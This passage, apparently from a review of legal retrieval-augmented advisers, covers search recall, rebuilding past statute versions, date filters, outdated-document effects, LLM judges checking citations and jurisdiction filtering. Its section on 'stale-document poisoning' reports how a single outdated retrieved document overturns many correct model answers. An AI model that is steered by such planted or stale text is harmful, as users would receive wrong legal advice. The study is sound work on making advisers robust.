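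In a competition on this material, the organisers scored each search on 446 hidden questions. According to *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025* (2024), an entry in the competition, they used recall at 10 and mean average precision, which is higher when the needed passages appear near the top. If a question needs two passages and they appear at ranks 1 and 4, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2, or 0.75. If they appear at ranks 9 and 10, it falls to 0.16, although recall at 10 is 100% in both cases.

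ObliQA is probably easier than real compliance work. The model wrote each question from passages that had to contain the answer, so the question is likely to use the rulebook's own terms. A company that describes a new product and asks what it must do is much less likely to use those terms, which makes the relevant rules harder to find. The competition's score for written answers also doesn't penalize an answer for omitting an obligation that the search missed, because it checks coverage only of the obligations in the retrieved passages.

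### Searching with the legal issue

One remedy is to have a language model work out the legal issue before the search and add what it writes to the query. Zheng and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. They compared three instructions: paraphrase the question, answer it step by step, or identify the legal issue and state the applicable rule.

In one bar exam question, a newspaper prints old rumours about who a woman's real father was, and she sues for invasion of privacy. The paraphrase only reworded the question. The step-by-step answer was that she would lose because the newspaper's statements were true. The response to the third instruction listed the four kinds of invasion of privacy and picked out "public disclosure of private facts", the category that the labelled passage discusses.

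That text also suggested that truth might protect the newspaper, but according to the labelled passage, truth is no defence to such a claim. A guess can therefore supply the right search terms even when it gets the law wrong. This is safe only if the system searches with the guess but doesn't pass it to the generator, which might repeat the mistake as law.

The table gives recall at 10 for BM25 and for E5-large-v2, an embedding model. For housing, it counts questions for which the search found at least one labelled provision.

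| Text used for the search | Bar exam, BM25 | Bar exam, E5-large-v2 | Housing, BM25 | Housing, E5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 5.0% | 7.0% | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| With paraphrase | 5.0% | 6.1% | not tested | not tested |
| With step-by-step answer | 9.7% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 43.8% |
| With legal issue and rule | 11.3% | 15.9% | 51.1% | 52.7% |

Naming the issue and rule more than doubled recall on the bar exam questions. Paraphrasing didn't help, which suggests that long or awkward wording wasn't the main obstacle. On the housing questions, the gain was large for BM25 but only 2 points for E5-large-v2, whose results got worse with the step-by-step answer. Housing questions already name their subject, so the extra reasoning has less to uncover. A stronger language model would presumably identify issues better than GPT-3.5 did.

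A more recent study shows that search can still miss most of the relevant provisions. Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, tested search on 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law, using combinations of query rewriting, hybrid search and reranking. On average, the facts of a case cite about 4 provisions and the reference solution cites about 52. Depending on the set-up, the first ten results contained between 3.5% and 9.6% of the provisions in the solution, and the first 50 between 8.5% and 23.9%.

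The figures for ten results understate how well retrieval works, because ten results can cover only about a fifth of 52 provisions. Fifty results could cover nearly all of them, yet the best set-up still missed three-quarters. These cases are much broader than most people's questions, with a typical solution drawing on 12 different statutes. They fairly test an adviser that has to produce a full legal opinion, but they would exaggerate the difficulty of a question about a deposit.

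### Checking every provision

Ranking always requires a cut-off. An alternative is to have a language model examine each provision separately and decide whether it is relevant. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025), in *What Is the Law?*, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to do this across whole legal codes:

1. The program splits a code into its smallest numbered units and groups them into passages of about 1,000 words. It adds the headings above each passage, the definitions of its terms, and any opening or closing words on which a list item depends.
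2. The user describes what counts as relevant, and a language model turns the description into a detailed test.
3. A broad keyword filter reduces the code to several thousand candidates. The user can switch it off, at the cost of a longer search.
4. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, reads every candidate, applies the test and records its reasons.

Surani and colleagues compared STARA with three lists that people had compiled. They measured recall as the share of known items that STARA also found, and precision as the share of correct results in a random sample of 50.

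| Task | Already known | Newly found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that US agencies owe to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 99.5% | 96% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 99.8% | 98% |
| San Francisco city commissions | 111 | 33 | 100% | 94% |

The recall figures may be too high. The researchers who compiled the list of crimes searched for stock phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA's filter also relies on keywords, so both could miss the same oddly worded offence and the comparison would not reveal it. The new finds are still impressive, especially since government lawyers and researchers had previously tried and failed to produce a complete list.

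Afane and colleagues then gave STARA a harder task, answering 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance across the 50 states. Its answers matched a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor 83% of the time, compared with 64% for Lexis+ AI and 58% for Westlaw's tool. The researchers checked the 181 cases in which STARA had apparently found a law that didn't exist and concluded that the Department's lawyers had missed a real provision in 135 of them. With such corrections, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. The researchers did not check the commercial tools' errors as fully, so 83% is the fairer figure for comparison.

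STARA also missed 69 provisions or programmes that the Department had listed, about a third of them on just two questions. One was whether a state covers more non-profit organisations than federal law requires. States word this in many ways, and although a language model can handle such differences, the keyword filter sometimes removed the relevant provision before the model could read it. In other cases the rule was in a regulation or administrative guidance, but STARA searched only statutes.

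Speed also limits how STARA can be used. Running one task at a time, it took about 3.3 hours per question to survey all 50 states, or roughly four minutes per state. That is fast compared with the six months the Department's lawyers needed for their full survey, but slow for a tenant waiting in a chat window, so the method seems better suited to preparing answers to common questions in advance.

### Letting the model search again

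A language model can also direct the search itself. Such a system, often called an agent, writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. If the first result mentions a defined term or an exception in another section, the agent can look that up next, much as a lawyer would. But the agent may stop too early, especially when it finds a general rule that doesn't mention its exception.

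Prior and colleagues compared three ways of finding German law. The first was an embedding search that returned the six closest matches. In the second, the model read a statute's table of contents and chose which sections to open. In the third, ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web with their own queries. The table shows how often an answer received full marks for identifying the correct provisions.

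| Model | Provisions needed | Embedding search | Table of contents | Own web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One | 51% | 45% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several | 15% | 26% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 63% | 59% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 20% | 35% | 30% |

Embedding search did best when one provision was enough to answer the question, and the table of contents did best when the answer needed several. This makes sense, because a table of contents shows sections that belong together even if only one of them resembles the question. But the test probably favoured the table of contents, because the researchers wrote the questions that needed several provisions by first asking a language model to pick related sections from a statute's table of contents.

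The web results don't isolate the effect of repeated searching either, because every question depended on an older version of a law and the first two methods used a database that had already filtered the versions by date. Claude Opus 4.5 still did better with its own web searches than with embedding search when the answer needed several provisions. This is promising for agents, particularly if they can search a curated legal corpus. Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the answers, and it agreed with a legal expert less on this criterion than on the other three.

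Agents may also give different results each time they run the same search. Surani and colleagues asked the Deep Research agents from OpenAI and Google, along with Westlaw's survey tool, to list all federal crimes. They ran each system three times and used the run with the highest recall, and the results varied significantly between runs. Someone asking for advice would usually run the search once and could not tell whether it was one of the better runs.

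## Using the version of the law in force on the right date

A search can find the right section but return the wrong version of it. The version in force when the relevant events took place normally applies. The as-of date, the day whose law governs the facts, is often in the past because people usually ask about something that has already happened.

### Two opposite errors

Even courts can mistakenly apply a rule that a newer one has replaced. In October 2019, the Higher Administrative Court of Baden-Württemberg prohibited evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that the court relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced in September 2017. Critics of the ruling argued that the new limits, which were five decibels higher, should have applied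 because the building permit dated from November 2018.

The opposite error is to apply today's rule to older facts. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, the study with the question about the motorist's blood sample, Prior and colleagues describe an auditor who negligently approved false accounts in March 2020 and cost the company €1.2 million. At the time, the German Commercial Code capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. The cap for companies of this kind is now €1.5 million, so an adviser that reads the current text will wrongly tell the company that it can recover its full loss. The Thai sister's claim to the lump sum raises the same problem.

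An operator can avoid superseded rules by keeping only the newest texts in the corpus, but the adviser will then give wrong answers about facts that predate a relevant change in the law. Ranking recent documents higher has the same weakness.

### Which date counts

A single amendment has several dates. Suppose a parliament changes the rules on tenants' deposits:

| Date | Event | What the date determines |
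|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 | Parliament passes the act (enactment) | When the legislature made the change |
| 1 July 2026 | The act enters into force | When the new text becomes part of the law |
| 15 August 2026 | The operator adds the new text to the corpus | When the adviser can first use it |
| 1 January 2027 | The act starts to apply to newly signed leases | Which leases the new rule governs |

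The old rule still governs a lease signed in October 2026, even though the new text is already in force. A system that stores only the date of entry into force will wrongly apply the new rule. De Martim points out that the European Legislation Identifier, a standard for labelling legislation, records entry into force and applicability as separate properties.

The recording date shows which text the adviser had available. On 1 August 2026 it would still be using the old text, a month after the new one took effect. A "bitemporal" database stores both the period in which a rule has legal effect and the period in which the database contained it. An operator can then check both what the law was on 1 August and which text the adviser had that day, which helps when somebody complains about a wrong answer. Operators also need to distinguish the two periods for retroactive laws, which govern events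 from before their enactment.

Recording can lag by much more than six weeks. Prior, Hof and colleagues found that the version of Germany's act on privacy in telecommunications that took effect on 14 May 2024 was still missing from the online consolidated text on 30 July 2025. They also note that some cases need two versions. A criminal court must compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and apply the more lenient one.

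A tenancy question from Prior and colleagues shows how much can depend on a date. On 10 February 2025 a tenant receives notice to leave. He can't find another home, so on 20 February he emails the landlord to object on grounds of hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid because it isn't a letter signed by hand. Section 574b of the German Civil Code sets the required form, and it changed on 1 January 2025:

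| Version of § 574b(1) | Form required | Is an emailed objection valid? |
|---|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2024 | Written form, with a handwritten signature | No, the landlord is right |
| From 1 January 2025 | Text form: a readable statement on a durable medium that names the sender | Yes, the tenant is right |

The tenant sent his email in February 2025, so his objection is valid. An adviser using the older text would tell him it was invalid, and he might give up his home as a result.

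The model answer applies the version in force when the tenant objected. If the notice had arrived in December 2024 and the email had still followed in February, the date of the email would determine the version, unless a transitional rule provided otherwise. A program that took the first date in the question would select the wrong version.

### Rebuilding past versions from amendments

To answer such questions, an operator needs the old versions as well as the current one. These can be hard to obtain because legislatures often publish an amendment as a set of edits, without the complete new text. Prior, Hof and colleagues give a simplified example based on the German Criminal Code:

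1. The original rule is that the authorities prosecute property damage only if the victim files a complaint.
2. The first amendment inserts a sentence under which prosecution is automatic if the damage exceeds 10,000 euros.
3. The second amendment replaces "10,000 euros" in that sentence with "10,000 euros or affecting public infrastructure".

Combining the edits with the original is called consolidation. If a program fails to insert the sentence in step 2, it has nothing to edit in step 3. Working backwards from the current text is no easier because, as de Martim notes, an amending act typically gives the new wording without the words it replaces.

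Prior, Hof and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, apply 908 amendments from the German Federal Law Gazette. They also tested 117 chains of successive amendments, averaging 2.79 amendments each. The table shows how often the result matched the real text exactly, ignoring spaces.

| Law | Single amendments | Exact | Chains | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 177 | 59.3% | 9 | 55.6% |
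| Criminal Code | 162 | 75.9% | 28 | 28.7% |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 52.8% | 37 | 27.0% |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30.2% | 43 | 2.4% |
| All | 908 | 50.3% | 117 | 20.5% |

If each amendment had an independent 50.3% chance of success, a chain of average length would be right about 15% of the time. The actual figure, 20.5%, is not far off, so the errors seem to accumulate much as expected.

Standard measures of textual similarity did not reveal the problem. Average scores were roughly 88% to 98%, even for the chains, because a provision with one wrong word is still almost identical to the right one. A legal expert therefore examined 100 of the inexact results. In 36, the mistake changed something material, such as a condition, a threshold or a legal consequence. Another 12 had more serious errors, a category that includes confusing "may" with "must". If that sample is representative, nearly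 a quarter of the single amendments were materially wrong. Most of the mistakes would be easy to correct once noticed.

These figures probably overstate the difficulty for a current system. Stronger models are now available, and the researchers had to build their reference texts partly from PDF files, which introduced errors, especially for the Income Tax Act. But they also left out retroactive amendments, which are particularly difficult for a system that has to get dates right.

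Programs with fixed rules can work very well where drafting is uniform. Prior, Hof and colleagues cite a Japanese program from 2008 that worked from structured files and reached 99.47% accuracy with 16 text patterns, and a Greek one from 2016 that worked from inconsistent PDFs and reached only 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections. In France, *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) reports that its program, Legistix, automated 93% of the consolidation steps that people had previously done by hand. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (2025), by Etcheverry and colleagues, describes an early attempt with a generative model that succeeded on just over 63% of a difficult French bill. The studies measure success differently, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods.

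A more ambitious idea from the French project is for parliament to vote on the consolidation program together with the amending text. The new version would then be available as soon as the amendment was published, and nobody would have to reconstruct it.

### What models remember about versions

Models answer questions about a law's history much less accurately than questions about its content. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this with *LexKairos*, a benchmark of Chinese law on which eight models answered from memory. When asked which version of a named law was in force on a given date, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on scored highest, at 60.6%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.0% without extended reasoning and 58.6% with it.

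On average, 85% of wrong answers named the right statute but gave the wrong version label. GPT-5.4 most often left the label out, which under the test's rules meant the unamended law. With reasoning on, it omitted fewer labels but invented more, which makes sense because reasoning can't recover a date the model never learned.

The models did better when the question contained more of the answer. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 were right 92.9% of the time when asked whether a named version was in force on a given date, although guessing would score about 50% on a yes/no question. In a separate task, the strongest models counted the days between two events in a court case with about 98% accuracy. So a good model can work with dates reliably, but it lacks a dependable record of when each version began and ended, which a database can supply.

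### A test with dated questions

Prior and colleagues tested whether such a database helps. They took successive versions of provisions from six German federal statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act. Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked whether a change affected something substantive, such as a right, a deadline or an amount. It then wrote a case whose date determined which version applied, and a reference answer.

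All the questions were therefore machine-generated. Two senior law students and a fully qualified lawyer checked 697 of them and accepted 312. They rejected the rest for reasons such as legal errors in the answer, purely editorial changes, or cases that came out the same under both versions. Because they rejected more than half, a similar benchmark without an expert check would be hard to trust.

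Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on amendments made after 1 November 2024, which were not in the training data of the two models tested on these questions. Another 113 require an older version of one provision. The remaining 84 require several provisions, at least one in an older version.

The models answered from memory, with web search, with embedding search and with a statute's table of contents. In the last two settings, a program first extracted the date from the question and removed every version of the law not in force on that date. DeepSeek received web results from a separate program instead of writing its own queries. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks for the legal outcome.

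| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Dated embedding search | Dated table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Recent amendment | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| Older version, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Older version, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Older version, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
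| Older version, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Older version, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| Older version, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

The two settings with a date filter did best for every model and every kind of question. Web search was much less predictable. It greatly improved both Claude models, but ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it than from memory. With web search, answers about older law scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the facts dated from after October 2014 than when they were earlier. This is consistent with search engines favouring current texts. The other settings showed no significant difference, so the researchers describe their evidence for a recency bias in the models themselves as mixed.

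Outcome accuracy overstates the quality of the answers, because many of the questions come down to yes or no. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome from memory 40% of the time, but none of those answers received full marks for reasoning. With dated retrieval, it reached the right outcome in 83% of cases but received full marks for reasoning in only 46% to 50%.

The scores from memory are also somewhat unfair to the Claude models. The instructions required every model to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if the information was insufficient. This setting provided no texts, so declining was arguably the right response. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of its 115 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 in its single-provision group. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, which is more dangerous for someone who doesn't know the law has changed.

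The researchers then removed the date filter for some of the questions and saw a "substantial drop in accuracy". They give no figures and don't identify the questions, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed. The comparison with web search doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because the dated settings also had a clean collection of statutes. Still, the two dated settings performed similarly on recent amendments, which suggests that having the right version mattered more than how the system searched for it.

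Each question in this test contained an explicit date that a simple program could extract, but members of the public may not give one. A tenant might write that the landlord has rejected an email, without saying when anything happened. If the system assumes today's date, the filter will remove the version the tenant needs, and a better search can't bring it back. It would be safer for the system to ask for the date whenever the relevant provisions have changed recently.

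### When an outdated passage overrides the right answer

Without a filter, an outdated passage can do more harm than no passage. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, 100 from law and the rest from medicine, software and online platform policies. The researchers first asked a model each question without documents. They kept the questions it answered correctly, added one outdated document, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

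In an experiment that seems to have used only medical questions, an outdated document overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. Those rates rose to 66% and 75% when the models were instructed to follow the document if it conflicted with their existing knowledge. With that instruction, the rates for four Llama and Qwen models across all four fields ranged from 17% to 91%, with medicine the most affected and software the least. More knowledge gave little protection, since one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

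Telling the model to follow the document makes the test harsher, but it is realistic for legal advice. Operators often tell the generator to rely on the retrieved law rather than its memory, as Prior and colleagues did. This is sensible when the retrieved law is right. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time. The same tendency to follow documents makes the answer wrong when the search returns an old version.

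Putting a date on the document helped surprisingly little. In 50 cases the researchers kept the old document and the question the same and changed only the date the answer was for, so that the document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. The models' answers hardly changed. But when the text also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when this was stated in prose and in all 50 when it was in a table. Smaller models improved less. An operator should therefore label the old Section 574b "applied until 31 December 2024" instead of giving only its publication date.

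Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher. With accurate dates, this reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o on medical and legal questions. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could push the outdated document to the top. They tested questions about current rules, so their figures don't show how much this method harms answers about older facts. In the auditor's case from 2020, it would favour the wrong version of the law.

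The reverse failure, where a model ignores the supplied text and repeats an older version from memory, may be much less common. *BLT* (2023) gave models sections of the US Code with small but important changes and asked for the amended text. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in 17 of 1,000 attempts. That model is now very old, and copying a passage is easier than giving advice, so the result is weak evidence about current advisers.

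### Version records and date filters

All this supports de Martim's argument that a provision's dates should be a condition of the search. For example, Article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution lists social rights, and amendments added housing in 2000, food in 2010, transport in 2015 and a basic income provision in 2021. If someone asks whether the right to housing existed in 1999, the correct answer is no. But the successive versions share most of their words, so their embeddings are close together and the retriever can't reliably choose between them by similarity.

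Storing a complete copy of the constitution after every amendment would preserve the 1999 text, but it would also fill the index with identical copies of articles that hadn't changed. Those copies could take up most of the first *k* results. De Martim prefers a temporal knowledge graph, a database that links each version of a provision to the official acts that began and ended it. For an as-of date *T*, the system keeps only versions that satisfy

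start of validity ≤ *T* < end of validity

where a current version has no end date. If no version meets the condition, the system reports that instead of offering the nearest one. The same record can include court rulings that change what a provision means without changing its text.

A language model still has to query this database. If it writes its own database query, it may forget the condition on dates. The query will run without an error and return a repealed rule. De Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, therefore proposes a fixed set of operations from which the model can choose. For the tenant's question, they could run as follows:

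1. Find the permanent identifier for Section 574b.
2. Retrieve the version valid on 20 February 2025.
3. Add the headings and provisions needed to interpret it.
4. Retrieve the act that introduced this version.

The system keeps a log, so a lawyer can see which date and version it used. Given the same identifier and date from the model, steps 2 to 4 always produce the same result. The model can still choose the wrong provision or date, skip a step, or misstate the result. *Deterministic Legal Agents* specifies a design and doesn't measure how often a working system gives correct answers.

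The main burden is legal work. Someone with legal expertise has to connect the documents to the database, check the result and update it as amendments and rulings arrive. Each jurisdiction needs its own version because drafting conventions and the effects of legal acts differ. Some countries also lack suitable source texts. Germany, for example, has no public, authoritative, machine-readable archive of past consolidated statutes, so Prior and colleagues used buzer.de, a private website with unofficial texts. The work may well be manageable for an adviser limited to one country's housing law, but one that covers everything would need far more.

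Implied repeal is harder to solve with money. In an express repeal, the new act identifies the provision it ends, so the operator can enter an end date. In an implied repeal, also called tacit repeal, a new act conflicts with an older rule without mentioning it. Suppose an old act lets landlords charge a fee for administering deposits, and a new consumer act bans all charges beyond the rent and the deposit. Lawyers may conclude that the old fee rule no longer has effect, but they may also disagree, and no official act gives an end date. Until a court decides, the database will show both rules as in force.

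De Martim argues that when such a conflict arises, the system should rely on an authoritative decision or flag the matter for legal interpretation rather than resolve it by itself. This seems right, but the system can flag a conflict only if someone has noticed it. If no one has, an adviser with an excellent version record could still tell the tenant that the fee is lawful.

### Checking whether a cited source is still current

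An operator can add a second language model, a "judge", to check for outdated sources before the user receives the answer. The judge often has a record of which documents have replaced which. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) studies what happens when that record has gaps, as real records usually do.

They used 48 cases in which one Internet Engineering Task Force technical standard replaced another, because the organization's index provides a reliable answer key. For each case, they wrote an answer that cited the old standard for a date after its replacement, which the judge should reject. They also wrote correct answers to catch judges that use shortcuts. Some cited the old standard for a date when it was still current, and others cited a standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

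With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple program that looked up each citation in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 citations each judge caught. In every setting, the judge could also read the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards.

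| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Same record, labelled unverified | Same record, with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. The judges passed most of the missed citations without comment, although they had enough evidence to suspect a replacement. Changing "in force" to the more accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't help them catch the citations that the incomplete record had made them miss. A warning that the record might be incomplete helped three of the judges catch most of these, but it also brought back false alarms. For example, GPT-5.5 wrongly reported a replacement for 8 of the 48 standards that a newer document had only updated. It had made no such mistakes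 with the incomplete record and no warning.

The judges seem to have taken similarity between two documents as a sign that one had replaced the other. When they read the texts without a record, every updated standard they wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the newer document. This could be a serious weakness in law, where an amending act often has nearly the same title as the act it amends but leaves most of that act in force. The test covered only the replacement of whole documents, so it doesn't show whether a judge would notice that one subsection had changed.

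The results suggest keeping the two checks separate. A program could look up every citation in the record, while the judge reads the texts without seeing the record. Of these 48 outdated citations, the lookup would have caught the 24 whose replacements remained in the record, and GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the other 24 without seeing the record. A person would then have to deal with the false alarms, including the 8 GPT-5.5 raised about updated standards when it had no record.

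## Checking that a rule applies to this place, body and person

A rule can be in force on the right date and still not govern the user's case, for example because it comes from a neighboring city or covers a different group of people. Often, nothing in the retrieved passage shows this.

### Facts that a passage leaves out

Apart from its dates, four facts decide whether and how a rule applies:

- Jurisdiction: where the rule has effect, and on what matters.
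- Issuing authority: the body that made the rule, which must have power over the matter.
- Regulated subject: the people, organisations or activities that the rule covers.
- Rank: the rule's position relative to other rules. A city notice, for example, can't normally override a national statute.

An operator can store these facts as metadata, meaning labels that the system keeps alongside a document's text.

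A place name alone isn't enough to identify which rule applies. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (2026), which presents a collection of US local ordinances, warns that city and county codes are not interchangeable. In the Northeast, towns keep more of the power over land use, while counties often have administrative, health or enforcement functions. Someone there who wants to build a garage is subject to both codes, so a search limited to the right area could still return the code of the body that doesn't decide on garages.

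A retrieved case can come from the right jurisdiction but concern the wrong statute and kind of proceeding. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about certain deadlines under Bankruptcy Rule 4004, and it described and cited a case about tax court deadlines under a section of the federal tax code. Both sets of rules are federal, so a filter for US federal law would have let the case through. The system also needed to check which statute and kind of proceeding the case concerned. The researchers couldn't tell whether the excerpt given to the model lacked that information or the model failed to use it.

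Legal sources that didn't apply contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% of those from Westlaw's tool. These figures include overruled cases as well as sources from the wrong place, statute or court. Westlaw's tool also confused the rank of courts, producing an answer in which Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

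### When the user leaves out the place

Labels on the documents don't help if the system knows nothing about the user. People often leave out where they live or what category they fall into, because they don't realise the answer depends on it.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested which country's rules models use when a prompt doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", and submitted them in English and Chinese to GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat. With no added instructions, the four US models answered 29% of the English prompts with US rules and 43% of the Chinese prompts with Chinese rules. Most of their other answers compared several countries or stayed general. When told to give a single answer, the seven models used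 US rules for 75% of the English prompts and Chinese rules for 53% of the Chinese prompts.

The language of a question is a poor guide to which law applies. A Chinese student in Berlin may ask about her lease in Chinese, but she needs German law. The prompts were bare phrases and the researchers gave the models no legal texts, so the percentages don't predict how often a real adviser would go wrong. The effect of the instruction is still a useful warning, because an operator who wants short, direct answers might easily write a similar instruction.

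Wang and Suresh recommend asking for the location when it is missing, or stating at the start which place the answer assumes. They also note that frequent questions burden users, particularly newcomers who don't know the official terms. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual evaluation, has a test that could help decide when to ask. It checks whether people in several regions could ask the same question and get different correct answers because their local rules differ. *WildSEEK* (2026) has a grading rule for deciding whether the user has already given the place. The jurisdiction counts as known only if the user gives an explicit cue, such as the name of a US state or a reference to Britain's NHS.

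An AI adviser may need a more precise location than the country, because local rules may settle questions about planning or traffic. *Place Matters* (2025) specifies the city for this reason when it compares hallucination rates for Los Angeles, London and Sydney. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system that has the user select a location first, then asks about other missing facts and offers answers to choose from. These options should make answering easier for someone who doesn't know the legal categories. A system with retrieval could also search first and ask only about the facts on which the retrieved rules differ.

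*UAE GovTrust Scope Filtering Gains and Routing Failures in Bilingual Public Service* (2026) studies questions that name several places with different roles, as when someone lives in one emirate and wants to license a shop in another. A program that only looks for place names can't tell which one matters. The system in *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) mostly matches the question against a list of 68 names and uses GPT-4o mini for phrases such as "Chinese regulations", but it doesn't identify each place's role in the question.

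An AI adviser that answers for several places at once doesn't need to ask which one applies, but it can attach the right conclusions to the wrong places. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 16-year-old who buys a paid online membership. In China the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel the contract, and in Germany the contract may need a legal representative's consent or later approval. When only one jurisdiction was named, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion for 99.6% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 98.3%. When the models had to match all three jurisdictions to conclusions from a list, GPT-5.6 fell to 43.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 to 86.9%.

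GPT-5.6's low score may partly reflect how it formatted its answers rather than legal mistakes. It scored only 47% to 51% on the individual jurisdictions, so when it failed, it seems to have usually got all three wrong. If it had only swapped two countries, the third would have been right. Yang and colleagues also tried retrieval, using a keyword search to identify the jurisdiction and fetch law from the matching collection. This did little to improve the combined score for correct answers and correct citations.

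### Place as a ranking signal or a condition

Once the system knows the place, it can either add a bonus to the ranking scores of matching documents (a soft weight) or remove every document that doesn't match (a hard filter).

The following example is constructed. A café owner in the city of Aldmere asks what it costs to put tables on the pavement. Aldmere and its neighbour Brackwell have issued nearly identical notices with different fees. Brackwell's notice refers to "café tables", while Aldmere's refers to "furniture outside catering premises", so Brackwell's is slightly closer to the question. A national roads act also applies in both cities. The soft design uses this score, where *match* is 1 if the document covers Aldmere and 0 if it doesn't:

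score = 0.95 · similarity + 0.05 · match

| Document | Similarity | Match | Soft weight | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackwell notice | 0.91 | 0 | 0.865 (first) | Excluded |
| Aldmere notice | 0.84 | 1 | 0.848 (second) | First |
| National roads act | 0.62 | 1 | 0.639 (third) | Second |

Under the soft design, Brackwell's notice ranks above Aldmere's. The generator may still choose the right fee if it receives both notices and each is labelled with the city that issued it. But if twelve other neighbouring cities had copied Brackwell's wording, Aldmere's notice would drop to fourteenth and miss a cut-off of ten. Doubling the weight for place to 0.10 would put Aldmere's notice first here, but another pair of notices might need a larger weight.

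The hard filter removes Brackwell's notice no matter how well it matches the question. The filter must select documents that cover Aldmere, because selecting only those issued by Aldmere would also remove the national act.

Now suppose the labelling program misreads a letterhead and marks Aldmere's notice as Brackwell's. Under the soft design, the notice's score falls to 0.798, but it still ranks second and reaches the generator. The hard filter removes it, leaving only the national act, which doesn't set the fee. The adviser then has no basis for an answer and might wrongly say that no fee applies.

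Such errors are likely when software writes the labels. Shah and colleagues had an AI system extract links between old and new clauses from 111 documents on rooftop solar power in eight Indian jurisdictions. Two of the researchers checked 34 of the links and found that 5 recorded a change that hadn't happened. The sample was small, and extracting these links is harder than reading a city's name, but even low error rates add up across filters. If wrong labels for place, subject and date each excluded 3% of the correct documents, and the errors were independent, a system that filtered on all three would lose about 9% of them.

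Research on soft weights is encouraging, though it doesn't test near-identical rules from different places. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that putting metadata at the start of each passage raised the share of general questions with the needed context in the first five results from 33% to 55%, using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. When content and metadata were scored separately, a moderate weight for metadata worked best, and using either alone made results worse. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) also found large gains from adding each document's identity to its passages, on questions that contained a short cue to the right paper. Both results fit the earlier finding that document summaries help a search find the right contract.

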